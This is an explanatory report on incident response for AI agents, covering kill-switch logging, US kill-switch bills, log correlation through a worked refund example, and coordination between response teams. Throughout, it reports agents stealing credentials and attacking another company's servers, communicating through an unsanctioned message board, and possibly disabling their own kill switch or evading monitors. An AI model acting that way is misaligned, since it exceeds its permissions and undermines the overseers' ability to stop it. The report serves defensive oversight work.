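In the summer of 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, and the new code reused the flag that had once switched it on. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag worked properly on seven servers and activated Power Peg on the eighth. Years earlier, Knight had moved the check that stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, so the function kept sending orders to the market.

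Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but did not know the cause. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those orders activated Power Peg on these servers too. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

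The staff had reason to try going back to the previous version, which is a standard remedy. Cutting the system's connection to the exchanges would have stopped the trading whatever the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for guiding staff in such an incident, and that its technology team tried to diagnose the fault while the system was still trading.

### What the stop itself must log

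A stop changes the evidence, so investigators need a record of it. The record should contain:

- who ordered the stop, who carried it out, and on what grounds
- its scope, such as copy 3 alone or every record-moving agent, and anything responders deliberately left running
- when they gave the order, when each system received it, and when it took effect there
- what failed to stop, including systems that did not reply
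- what they copied beforehand, with the hashes, and what they lost

A kill switch can take effect minutes after the order. In the token example, the company gives the order at 02:15:06, but the database accepts deletions until 02:19:06. If the record contains only the earlier time, an investigator may attribute the 240 later deletions to a different agent or an intruder.

The record also helps explain why a log ends, which the log alone may not show. Microsoft's example kill command specifies only the agent and a reason, so the software would have to add the rest of the record automatically.

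IT Brew raises the possibility of an agent turning off its own kill switch. Operators should therefore run the switch, and store its record, on a system that the agent's credentials cannot reach. The concern is practical because the secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring sensors. A regular drill would show whether the switch works and give the operator a measured value for L.

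### The House bill

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill would require some AI companies to be able to stop inference, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut their systems down. It would cover companies that offer others an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, if they earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year.

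The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take proportionate action if the Secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day, and asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order and the government would have no switch of its own.

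The bill has some useful rules on evidence. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and telemetry (the data the model produces about its own operation). The company must confirm that it has carried out the order, and the department must verify this through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review.

But the bill does not define telemetry, so a company might keep its usage statistics and let the agents' memory and temporary files disappear. The bill also does not require the company to copy anything before the shutdown. The duty to preserve evidence begins only with a government order, so it would not apply when a company stops its own system, as OpenAI did in July.

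The required controls cover only access to the model, not its access to other systems. A company could stop all inference and still leave stolen credentials, new administrator accounts and scheduled scripts in place. The department could address this in the voluntary shutdown standards the bill requires it to publish within 180 days.

It is unclear whether the bill would have applied to the Hugging Face attack, because it excludes events that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and supporters could argue that Hugging Face's servers were not one, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". Stating that the exclusion does not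 apply to any test that affects an outside system would settle the matter.

### Does a shutdown come too late?

Garrett Gross, an executive at the access-control company Portnox, argues in SC Media that by the time anyone uses a kill switch, "the model has already acted". He would give every agent its own identity and automatically revoke its access when its behaviour departs from policy, an approach that would benefit his company. He still accepts the bill as a backstop for the worst case.

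Other critics doubt that the government could act in time. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that officials could use such a law immediately against an intrusion. He also fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies do only the legal minimum. The article adds that the bill may be a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. But the text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced its involvement.

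Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, would have lawmakers require monitoring instead of a kill switch. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes him as saying that there are not yet AI systems that "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". OpenAI's agents did take over computers in July, but the company eventually stopped them, so his statement is still narrowly correct.

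The reply to Gross is that a late stop can still prevent much of the damage. On 11 July, almost eleven and a half hours passed between the first theft of Hugging Face's production secrets and the agents' first command on its systems. A stop in that time would have been too late to prevent the theft but could have prevented much of what followed. If Knight's losses had built up evenly, cutting off its trading after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million.

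OpenAI did not use a kill switch that day because it did not yet know that its agents were attacking anyone. Gates is therefore right that monitoring matters, but an operator that gets a warning must also be able to act on it. A federal order would probably have come even later than OpenAI's own decision. The bill may therefore be most useful for making companies build and maintain shutdown controls before they need them.

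### The Senate bill and the state of play

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a simpler rule in his AI Emergency Button Act. Developers would have to build a kill switch, but they would decide whether to use it. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that an open-ended requirement could extend to search engines and medical software. He proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as a further delay. The cost and revenue thresholds in the House bill would exclude most of the products that worried Paul.

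Giella reports that a third proposal, the bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, would direct NIST to develop standards for tracking agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time, and granting or revoking their access. The bill comes closer than either kill switch bill to addressing the credential problems in the July incident, but it directly instructs NIST, not the companies that run agents.

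None of the three had become law by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Congressman Ted Lieu (2026), who argued in August that continuing hacks by AI agents made the bill urgent, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. After that, its supporters would have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, lists a kill switch among the ideas under discussion but finds no clear consensus on what a final law would contain.

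## How are the separate records joined into one timeline?

The record of a stop covers one moment in an incident and may name only the process that responders ended. To learn what started the harm and whether it continued after the stop, an investigator has to connect that record to logs from several other systems. Each connection needs a join key, such as a token identifier that appears in both logs.

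Suppose Owen, who works in customer service, starts a support agent at 10:00 to deal with complaints about late parcels. At 10:02 the agent delegates the refunds to a sub-agent, which receives its own token, valid for 15 minutes. From 10:03 the sub-agent issues 20 refunds a minute, many of them to customers who are owed nothing. An engineer notices and kills the parent agent's process at 10:10, but the sub-agent keeps issuing refunds until its token expires at 10:17. It makes 140 refunds before the engineer kills the parent process and another 140 in the seven minutes after.

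At first, the investigator has only a question from the finance team about one refund, R-1200, which went to a customer whose parcel had arrived on time.

### Working back from one refund

| Step | Record to open | Join key | What the investigator finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The harm | Payment system's log | Refund number R-1200 | A refund requested with token t-8802 |
| 2. The credential | Authorisation server's list of tokens | Token identifier t-8802 | A token for issuing refunds, valid from 10:02 to 10:17 |
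| 3. Its issue and delegation | Authorisation server's exchange log | t-8802, listed beside the earlier token t-8801 | Agent support-4 passed authority from Owen's login to refund-helper-9 |
| 4. The agent instance | Register of running agents | Instance name refund-helper-9 | The machine, the model version and trace 4bf9 |
| 5. The trace and inputs | Trace store and transcripts | Trace identifier 4bf9 and the tool call's own identifier | An instruction from support-4 to refund everyone on a list |
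| 6. The stop order | Kill switch's record | Instance name support-4 | The parent ended at 10:10, and nobody ordered a stop for refund-helper-9 |
| 7. Activity after the stop | Logs of every system the agents could reach | t-8802, trace 4bf9 and any other token made from t-8801 | 140 more refunds |

An investigator who starts with the payment system does not need to guess which agent was responsible before opening a transcript. They also start from a log outside the agents' control.

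At step 5 the investigator has to decide which agent introduced the error. *AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, includes a rule for this. If an agent faithfully carries out a faulty instruction, the main suspect is the agent that issued it. The refunds only carried the error forward, so the investigator should find out how support-4 compiled its list. If support-4 had asked for refunds only on late parcels, responsibility would stay with refund-helper-9.

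The first six steps trace one refund back to its origin. Step 7 checks whether support-4 started other helpers that did something else. Searching the exchange log for every token made from t-8801 would reveal the helpers that received their own tokens. Reid and colleagues treat a sub-agent that keeps running after its supervisor has ended as a sign of a gap in how the organisation manages its agents' identities and life cycles. They recommend that a supervisor's shutdown also signal its sub-agents to stop.

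### How a trace identifier travels

The sub-agent's refund requests reach the payment system over the web, and each one can carry a trace identifier in a header, a line of information that accompanies the request. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), the web standard for this, defines the header's format:

```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The opening "00" is the version. The 32 characters after it identify the whole trace, and the next 16 identify the operation that sent this request. The last two characters are flags, which currently indicate only whether the caller may have recorded its part of the trace.

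Each service that takes part in the trace keeps the long identifier and replaces the short one with the identifier of its own current operation. When the sub-agent calls a gateway and the gateway calls the payment system, the payment system receives the same trace identifier and the identifier of the gateway's operation. The investigator can use these to work back to the support agent. A service that doesn't do its own tracing can forward the header unchanged.

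If a request arrives without a header, or with one the service cannot read, the service creates a new trace identifier. This can mislead an investigator because the broken trace looks complete. If this happened to R-1200, its trace would have a valid identifier but would begin at the payment system, with no sign that an agent was involved.

The standard also lets services start a new trace to reduce privacy risks. It gives the example of a service that does this only for authentication requests to or from outside services. A company that outsources its logins could therefore lose the trace when the sub-agent gets its token, which is why step 3 relies on token identifiers.

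Some older systems store only 16 characters of the trace identifier, and W3C recommends that they use the rightmost 16. A search for the full identifier will find nothing in such a system, so the investigator should also search for the rightmost 16 characters.

A trace identifier is poor evidence of who made a request. The caller supplies it, and W3C warns that an attacker can forge identifiers that collide with real ones. Pei's draft forbids systems from accepting another organisation's trace identifiers as proof of identity. The header also must not contain personal information, so it cannot name Owen. The investigator needs the trace identifier to find the job that a request apparently belonged to, and the token to find whose authority the request used.

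### Where trace identifiers get lost

W3C defines the header only for HTTP, the protocol that web requests use, but agents do much of their work without HTTP. W3C leaves other protocols to separate specifications.

Timelines commonly have gaps where requests pass through a queue. If the gateway queues refund requests for a worker program to collect later, the gateway's developers have to copy the header into each message and the worker's developers have to read it back. Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Erlang/Elixir TraceParent Header* lists message queues and custom protocols among the cases where developers may need to do this by hand. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, adds that routers and messaging systems do not automatically forward non-standard tracing headers. A worker may also combine 50 refunds into one bank file, but the standard header has room for only one parent operation,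 so Pei's format lets an event list several.

Shell commands have no headers, so OpenTelemetry's *Environment Variables as Context Propagation Carriers*, a release-candidate specification, passes the trace identifier through an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts. The parent program copies its own variables, adds the identifier and gives the copy to the new program. OpenTelemetry leaves this last step to the application's developers, and warns against putting sensitive information in these variables because other programs may be able to read them.

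Joining records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, depends partly on configuration. According to Anthropic's documentation, tracing is still in beta and off by default. When it is on, Claude Code passes the trace identifier to every shell command, but not the settings that control where a program sends its traces. A command that produces its own records may therefore have nowhere to send them unless the developer supplies an address.

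Claude Code also sends the identifier to Anthropic's own service and to tools that it reaches over HTTP, but not to other companies' model services. If a company routes its model requests through its own proxy, Claude Code by default stops sending the identifier altogether, because some proxies reject headers they do not recognise. The same setting controls the shell variable, so adding a proxy can break the links to both tools and shell commands. A session that a person runs at a terminal ignores any identifier from outside, to avoid picking up an unrelated one, and starts its own trace even if another traced program launched it.

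Agents reach some tools through the Model Context Protocol, whose developers have now settled on "traceparent", with no prefix, as the name of the field that links logs. A variant such as "io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent" would break the link. The shared name does not join the logs by itself. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the protocol's Ruby software passes the field through unchanged but does not depend on OpenTelemetry, so developers have to connect it to their tracing software themselves, and some may never do so. GitHub's *Built-in telemetry support* describes passing trace identifiers between an application and GitHub's command-line agent as an advanced feature that most users don't need. That is reasonable advice for measuring performance, but an investigator would want the feature on.

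Killing a process can also remove part of its trace. Anthropic's agent software sends traces and logs every five seconds by default, and Anthropic warns that killing the process loses anything not yet sent. Longer-running operations matter more in the refund example, because tracing software sends the record of an operation only when the operation ends. Support-4 was still waiting for its helper at 10:10, so its record of the delegation never left the machine. Every refund in the trace store would refer to a parent operation that is missing from the store. The trace identifier would still group the refunds, and the authorisation server's 10:02 entry would show where they came from.

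By default, Anthropic's software also gives no warning when it can't deliver its records. The agent keeps running and the records are lost. An investigator who can't find a record should therefore check whether the agent's other records from the same minutes arrived.

### What a common format adds

An investigator has to search logs from different suppliers, each of which may use a different name for the same identifier. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) provides common field names and sorts events into classes, such as calls to a service or actions on a database. Version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added a set of fields called "ai_operation" for details such as the model and the number of tokens it processed, according to AWS. In lmodel's rendering of the schema, these fields can be added to records of service calls, database actions and program launches. A refund by an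 agent could then appear as an ordinary service call with extra fields, and the security team's existing searches would find it.

OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF*, a guide from a software security non-profit, contains sample agent records that use the "correlation_uid" field inconsistently. The record of one agent delegating to another has separate fields for the trace identifier and the operation's identifier, and repeats the trace identifier in "correlation_uid". In the record of a tool call, "correlation_uid" contains the identifier of that one call, and the trace identifier is absent. A company that copied both samples could search "correlation_uid" for a trace and find the delegation but none of the tool calls that followed.

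The samples also name the agent as the user and have no entry for a person like Owen. They place the model, the tool's arguments and the agent's stated reasoning under the heading "unmapped", outside the common fields. A tool that searches only the common fields would miss them.

Many companies will translate their records into OCSF from another format. Tenzir, which documents the framework, describes suppliers that write these translations and extend the schema for details specific to their source. Companies should keep the original logs because a translation may drop the token identifier, which the investigator needs for step 2. If the payment system never stored an identifier, no format can supply it.

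### Correcting the payment system's clock

The payment system's clock runs 40 seconds fast. Its last refund is timestamped 10:17:38, which is 38 seconds after the token expired. In all, 13 refunds seem to come after the token expired. An investigator who accepts those times might conclude that the token check failed, or that the sub-agent found a second credential, and spend days looking for it.

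To measure the error, the investigator needs an event that both clocks timed. The harness recorded when it sent the request for the first refund and when it received the reply, and the payment system must have logged the refund between those two moments. If the harness sent the request at `a` and received the reply at `b`, and the payment system logged the refund at `p`, then its clock is ahead by an amount `d`, where:

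`p − b ≤ d ≤ p − a`

For the first refund, `a` is 10:03:00.8, `b` is 10:03:01.4 and `p` is 10:03:41.1, so the payment clock was between 39.7 and 40.3 seconds fast. The last refund request was sent at 10:16:57.9, answered at 10:16:58.1 and logged at 10:17:38.0. Its quicker reply gives a narrower range of 39.9 to 40.1 seconds. The two ranges overlap, so there is no sign that the error changed during the incident, and the investigator can subtract 40 seconds from every payment log entry.

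| Refund | Payment system's time | Corrected time | What the correction shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-1001 | 10:03:41 | 10:03:01 | First refund |
| R-1128 | 10:10:02 | 10:09:22 | Came before the stop, not after it |
| R-1140 | 10:10:38 | 10:09:58 | Last refund before the stop |
| R-1141 | 10:10:41 | 10:10:01 | First refund after the stop |
| R-1268 | 10:17:02 | 10:16:22 | Came before the token expired, not after it |
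| R-1280 | 10:17:38 | 10:16:58 | Last refund, two seconds before the token expired |

Without the correction, 127 refunds would appear to come before the stop and 153 after it. The correction moves 13 refunds from one side of the stop to the other, which could matter in a dispute over how well the stop worked.

In this example, the gateway checks whether tokens have expired, and its clock is accurate. If the payment system had checked them instead, it would have started refusing the sub-agent at 10:16:20, when its own clock reached 10:17:00, and its log would contain no refunds that appear late. The investigator therefore has to find out which system made each decision and which clock it used.

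The investigator should keep the original times beside the corrected ones so that others can repeat the calculation. Pei recommends that systems record their clock quality when a diagnosis depends on the order of events on different machines. That record would have revealed the error before anyone based a theory on it.

### Ordering events by cause

When the investigator cannot measure the clock error, perhaps because the harness did not record its own times, they can still put many events in order by working out which must have happened before others could. The authorisation server must have issued t-8802 before the sub-agent used it for a refund, whatever the two clocks show. Similarly, one system must send a request before another can receive it and then reply.

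Pei's draft makes this a rule, so a causal link takes precedence over the clocks when the two disagree. It also requires each agent or tool to number its own records in order. The payment system's numbers show which of its refunds came first, but they can't be compared with the kill switch's numbers because the two systems count separately.

Chaining such links puts most of the example's events in order: Owen's login, the parent's instruction, the new token, the first refund and the 279 that followed. The links do not show where the stop belongs in that order, because killing support-4 sent nothing to the payment system, so neither the stop nor any refund depended on the other. The investigator can place the stop relative to the refunds only by comparing timestamps, and should state the margin of error.

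A company can create the missing link in advance by having its kill switch send the payment system two harmless entries, one just before it ends a process and one just after, each containing the number of the stop order. The payment system will log these entries among the refunds, so any refund logged before the first entry preceded the stop, and any logged after the second followed it. If the entries are four seconds apart, only the one or two refunds logged between them remain in doubt, however wrong the clock is.

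### Certain and probable matches

A match is close to certain if both records contain the same identifier and no other event could have it. The trace identifier is long enough that two honest systems are very unlikely to generate the same one by chance. A token identifier is even better because it is part of a signed token. The refund number is also good evidence if the payment system creates it and returns it to the harness, because the transcript then contains a number that the agent could not have known before the refund happened. This works even if the company has no tracing.

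An exact match on an identifier may still link one record to several. If a reply is slow, the harness may send the same request again, and the payment system may pay both. The investigator would then find one tool call and two refunds with the same identifier. Pei recommends checking for duplicates, but in this case the second refund is a real loss, and its entry should stay in the timeline.

If the records have no common identifier, the investigator can match them by time and content. The number of other refunds that will fit purely by chance is about:

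`E = q × w × s`

Here `q` is the number of refunds the other agents make per second, `w` is the time window in seconds, and `s` is the fraction of refunds with the same amount. Suppose two other copies of the sub-agent are each making 20 refunds a minute, so `q` is two-thirds. With a four-second window and an amount shared by one refund in 50, `E` is about 0.05, so there is roughly a 5% chance that another copy's refund will also fit. If every refund is for $25, `s` is 1 and `E` is about 2.7, so the match is worthless.

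Regular activity makes matching by time harder. The sub-agent issues a refund every three seconds, so shifting the payment log by 37 or 43 seconds lines it up with the transcript almost as well as shifting it by 40. At either wrong shift, only the first and last refunds would be unmatched. Investigators could identify the correct shift if the refunds had different amounts or order numbers.

Several weak matches can add up to a strong one if they are independent, as the shared identifiers did when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their evidence on 20 July 2026. But two matches based on the same source count as only one. For example, the payment system might have copied both the amount and the order number from the sub-agent's request. If the sub-agent sent the wrong order's details, both would be wrong.

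The timeline should mark each probable match and give the reason for it. Pei's format has separate labels for what a system observed directly, what an agent reported about itself, and what someone derived later. A match by time and amount belongs in the last category, and the investigator can replace it if an exact identifier turns up.

### What one missing link costs

The table below removes one link at a time from the refund example. It assumes that the transcripts do not contain refund numbers.

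| Missing link | What the records still show | What nobody can establish |
|---|---|---|
| The payment system logs a shared account instead of the token | 280 refunds and the trace identifier that came with them | On whose authority the agent made the refunds |
| The payment system stores no trace identifier | Refund-helper-9 made all 280 refunds under authority from Owen | Which tool call and inputs led to R-1200 |
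| Nobody logged the stop | The parent's records end at about 10:10 and the refunds at 10:17 | Whether anyone ordered a stop, and which refunds came after it |
| Nobody can measure the payment clock's error | The order of the 280 refunds | Exactly how many refunds came after the stop |

With a shared account, the trace identifier still points to refund-helper-9, and that agent's transcript leads to the parent and to Owen. But any program that could use the account could also have sent that identifier. Even if refund-helper-9 did make the refunds, it used the account's standing permission, not the authority Owen's login had given it. The records can't show whether Owen was entitled to pass on that permission.

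The missing trace identifier matters least when every refund had the same cause, such as one instruction from the parent covering the whole list. The investigator may then not need to know which call produced R-1200. But if the sub-agent assessed each customer separately, the investigator can't explain why it approved this refund.

Without a record of whether anyone ordered a stop, nobody can tell why the parent agent went silent at 10:10. If someone did, the company needs a kill switch that also reaches sub-agents. If no one did, it needs to find out why 280 refunds attracted no attention.

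The clock error causes the smallest loss because the investigator can put limits on its size. If the company knows only that the clock was wrong by less than a minute in either direction, about 40 refunds could have come before or after the stop, and the total after it would be between 133 and 173.

These losses are harder to repair when the systems belong to different companies. Reid and colleagues point out that each organisation's logs and identity system stay within that organisation and do not work together with those of others by default. If an outside supplier ran the payment system, the investigator might lose both the token identifier and the trace identifier, and could then connect a refund with an agent only by matching time and amount.

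### Why small gaps add up

A company may check each join separately and find that it works for 95% of events. If tracing an action from end to end takes four joins, and they fail independently, the share it can trace is:

`0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81`

Of 10,000 agent actions, about 1,850 would have a break somewhere between the harm and its origin. To trace 95% of actions end to end, the company would need each join to work about 98.7% of the time.

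Adding a second route between records can help more than improving the first. If the payment system stores both a token identifier and a trace identifier, and each leads to the right agent 95% of the time, both will fail for only 0.25% of events, provided that they fail independently. Under the same assumption, having two such routes at each of four joins would leave 99% of actions traceable.

The separate records often do not join. The Claude Code setting that stops the trace identifier from reaching tools also stops it from reaching shell commands. If a caller flags a trace as not to be recorded, every service that follows the flag may also leave it unrecorded. If the same 5% of events fail at all four joins, the company can still trace 95% of its actions. If a different 5% fail at each join, it can trace only 80%, which is the worst case. If the failures are independent, it can trace about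 81%.

These percentages are also averages over many incidents. All 280 refunds in this incident used the same token, so the investigator would have the delegation record (step 3) for all of them or none, depending on whether the authorisation server logged issuing the token.

More seriously, records go missing most often when something has gone wrong. Claude Code's optional record of tool output, for instance, covers only calls that return successfully. The records lost in a forced stop may describe the actions that led someone to order it. A company that measures its coverage during a normal week will probably overestimate how much it can trace after an incident. A better test would be to kill an agent halfway through a harmless task and then try to trace its last few actions from the receiving system's log.

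## How should the response teams share evidence and decisions?

The engineer who killed the support agent at 10:10 did not know its sub-agent still had a valid token. The identity team's exchange log listed the token, and the payment team could see refunds still going out. If the three had compared records and blocked the sub-agent at 10:12, the company would have issued about 100 fewer refunds.

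### The response cycle

NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, is now in its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It divides the work into six functions: Govern, Identify and Protect for preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover for the incident itself.

| Function | Usual work | What an agent changes |
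|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policy, roles and authority | Someone needs authority to stop a research run or an automated business process, as well as a server |
| Identify | Learn what the organisation runs and what could go wrong | The inventory has to include agents, their tools and credentials, and every copy of the model |
| Protect | Put safeguards in place | An agent can do harm with permissions it properly holds, so those permissions have to be narrow |
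| Detect | Find and analyse possible attacks | There may be no intruder, and the first sign may be in a transcript |
| Respond | Contain the incident and investigate it | Isolating one machine may leave sub-agents, tokens and jobs active elsewhere |
| Recover | Restore systems and operations | The restored agent may do the same thing again |

The previous version, from 2012, showed incident response as a cycle in which a separate team handled a rare incident, usually within a day or two, and reviewed it afterwards. Nelson and colleagues write that recovery now often takes weeks or months, so staff should often share lessons as soon as they identify them. With agents, sharing early matters even before anyone declares an incident, as it did with the message board that a team at OpenAI saw in May 2026.

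The guide uses the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers both events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority" and violations of security or acceptable-use policies. All seven of its examples involve an attacker. If an agent deletes a table using permissions the company gave it, the deletion may count as an incident only if it violates a company policy on what its agents may do. A company adapting an existing response plan should probably write that policy first.

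Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps AWS customers with incidents, advises companies to list an AI system's non-human identities, such as service accounts, keys and delegation tokens, before anything goes wrong. He also wants a decision tree showing what responders can isolate without breaking production, and the consequences of doing nothing.

Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop recommended basing containment on the agent's permissions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. In the refund example, responders would look up everything Owen's login had allowed the agents to do and block all of it.

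NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices, includes newer advice on recovery. The NSA is the US National Security Agency, and CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. "Super intelligence" in the title means present-day AI, because an executive order now directs US agencies to use that term, or "SI", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

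Before restarting an agent, operators should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. If the incident happened during training, the recovery should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. Merely training the model to stop writing about its plans, for instance, would make the behaviour harder to detect.

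### Who holds the evidence

| Team | What it usually holds | What it may miss on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Security operations | Alerts, network logs and machine logs | That the "intruder" is the company's own agent |
| Identity administrators | Records of tokens, delegation and revocation | What the agent did with its permission, and why |
| The team running the agent | Transcripts, configuration and the list of running copies | Effects in other systems |
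| Model and alignment researchers | Model versions, training history and earlier test results | That a behaviour they know about has just caused harm |
| Legal staff | Contracts, and duties to preserve or disclose evidence | Which technical records will disappear first |
| The model vendor | Its own request logs, changes to the model and reports from other customers | What happened inside the customer's systems |

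Nelson and colleagues' examples of response roles include leaders, lawyers, engineers, press officers and human resources staff, but nobody who studies a model's behaviour, such as an alignment researcher, who studies whether a model acts as its developers intend. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, partly fills this gap by putting AI engineers and data scientists on the response team. But its list omits identity administrators, who in the refund example had the only record linking the sub-agent to its parent.

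When a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor has the transcript and the customer has the logs from its identity provider, databases and cloud services. Nelson and colleagues point out that a service provider may notice malicious activity first, because it can compare events across its customers.

### One event, two files

Suppose the finance team reports the refunds to security, which opens a fraud case. The team running the agent notices the same refunds and files a quality problem because the model misread a list. Security finds that the token was valid and closes its case, since nobody broke in. The agent's team corrects the instructions and closes its case too. Both teams followed their procedures, but neither asked why the sub-agent kept running after its parent stopped.

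The Key Practices call the second kind of event an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or controls. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that the AI system causes a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident happens to a system or its data. One event can be both, as in July 2026, when OpenAI ran the agents and Hugging Face was the victim.

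When a malicious instruction hidden in the agent's inputs causes an action, the agencies treat that action as instructed, so it is not a control incident. The distinction helps responders decide what went wrong, but they rarely know the cause in the first hour. The faulty refund list might have come from a mistake by the model or from an instruction someone planted in a complaint about a late parcel.

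NIST is considering two parts for its planned update of SP 800-61, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*: a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Separate guidance makes sense because the repairs differ. A company should still open a single case for each incident, with a category field that can hold both labels and be updated as the evidence changes.

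### Arrangements that work under pressure

The single case needs a number that every team copies into its own tickets, along with the identifiers that link the underlying logs. For the refunds, these are refund R-1200, tokens t-8801 and t-8802, trace 4bf9 and the names of both agents. An administrator who later gets an alert about t-8802 can search for it and find that an incident is already open. The record should also list each decision, who made it and what that person knew at the time. Otherwise, reviewers can't tell a bad decision from a reasonable one made with incomplete evidence.

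Security teams often rank incidents by the systems or data an intruder has reached. OpenAI's first message board would have ranked very low, because the agents had permission to write the files. Companies therefore need severity triggers for behaviour too, and should page someone when:

- an agent uses a credential that nobody issued to it
- agents communicate through a channel that nobody set up for them
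- an agent tries to change, avoid or switch off a monitor
- an agent continues to act after a stop order.

An agent that uses a permitted tool for something outside its task is harder to judge. A single case may need only a same-day review, but a repeated pattern should raise the severity. NIST, NSA and CISA also want operators to score near-misses, which are events that carried a foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one. An agent's failed attack on OpenAI's package server on 8 May would have counted as at least a near-miss. The agencies' shutdown policies would also cover monitor outages, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This is sensible because an operator with a broken monitor can't tell whether the agents are behaving.

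An alert is of little use if nobody who sees it can act. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* describes an exercise in which a security team detects that stolen credentials are being used, but an analyst does not know who can approve disabling the account. Nelson and colleagues want the incident policy to specify which roles may disconnect or shut down systems. In CoSAI's sample chart for taking a model offline, the incident commander is accountable, an AI engineer does the work, legal staff are consulted and communications staff are informed.

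CoSAI divides the work clearly, but a commander who has to find a lawyer at night will lose time. For an urgent stop, the company should let the commander act first and take legal advice afterwards. It should name one commander and a deputy for every shift, and neither should need consent from the team whose deadline the stop would delay. Restarting should be harder than stopping, and the Key Practices would let runs start or resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Before deciding, those leaders should see every team's open questions, which OpenAI's leaders did not have on 7 July.

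Before an incident, companies also need to agree with outside providers on access to logs. Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts define what information will be shared and whether the provider may act for the customer, for example by immediately deactivating a service. For an agent, the contract should also require the provider to supply transcripts and the exact model version within a set time.

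Lawyers may also want to restrict access so that legal privilege can keep some documents out of court. For this reason, National Law Review advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. But this can make engineers reluctant to write things down or share them. Teams can compromise by keeping the factual timeline open to all responders and putting legal advice in a separate file.

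Joint exercises show whether these arrangements work. CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion exercises and practical drills that measure response times. An exercise based on the refunds could give the payment log to security, the exchange log to the identity team and the transcripts to the agent's team. It should end when the teams have blocked the sub-agent, because detection alone would not have stopped any of the refunds. FedScoop similarly recommends agreeing beforehand on what counts as success, since one team may be satisfied with an alert and another may expect containment.

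The scenario also has to include harm done by an agent. SecurityWeek reported that CISA's first AI exercise with industry covered incidents that endangered an AI system, other systems that the AI system enabled or created, or the information stored on any of them. On a strict reading, this would have excluded an agent breaking into an unrelated company.

### Do the Key Practices leave out identity?

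CoSAI's framework and the Key Practices, published a year apart, have different strengths. CoSAI's framework concentrates on attacks against AI systems and has only a brief entry for "rogue agentic AI", with the example of an agent that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". But it is specific about roles and records. It calls for logs that include the user or machine identity behind each action and a trace or session identifier, and for responders to make forensic copies before containment.

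The Key Practices cover agents that exceed their task much more thoroughly. According to National Law Review's summary, operators should preserve refused tool calls as well as successful ones, check similar agents for the same failure, and have people verify the key facts. They should also cross-check the evidence with models from a different family, presumably because related models may share a flaw.

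Practice 3.2 names four layers to monitor: the model, the harness, the host (the machine the agent runs on) and the network. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the practice leaves out identity (including access grants, service accounts and tokens), the layer through which a deployed agent acts.

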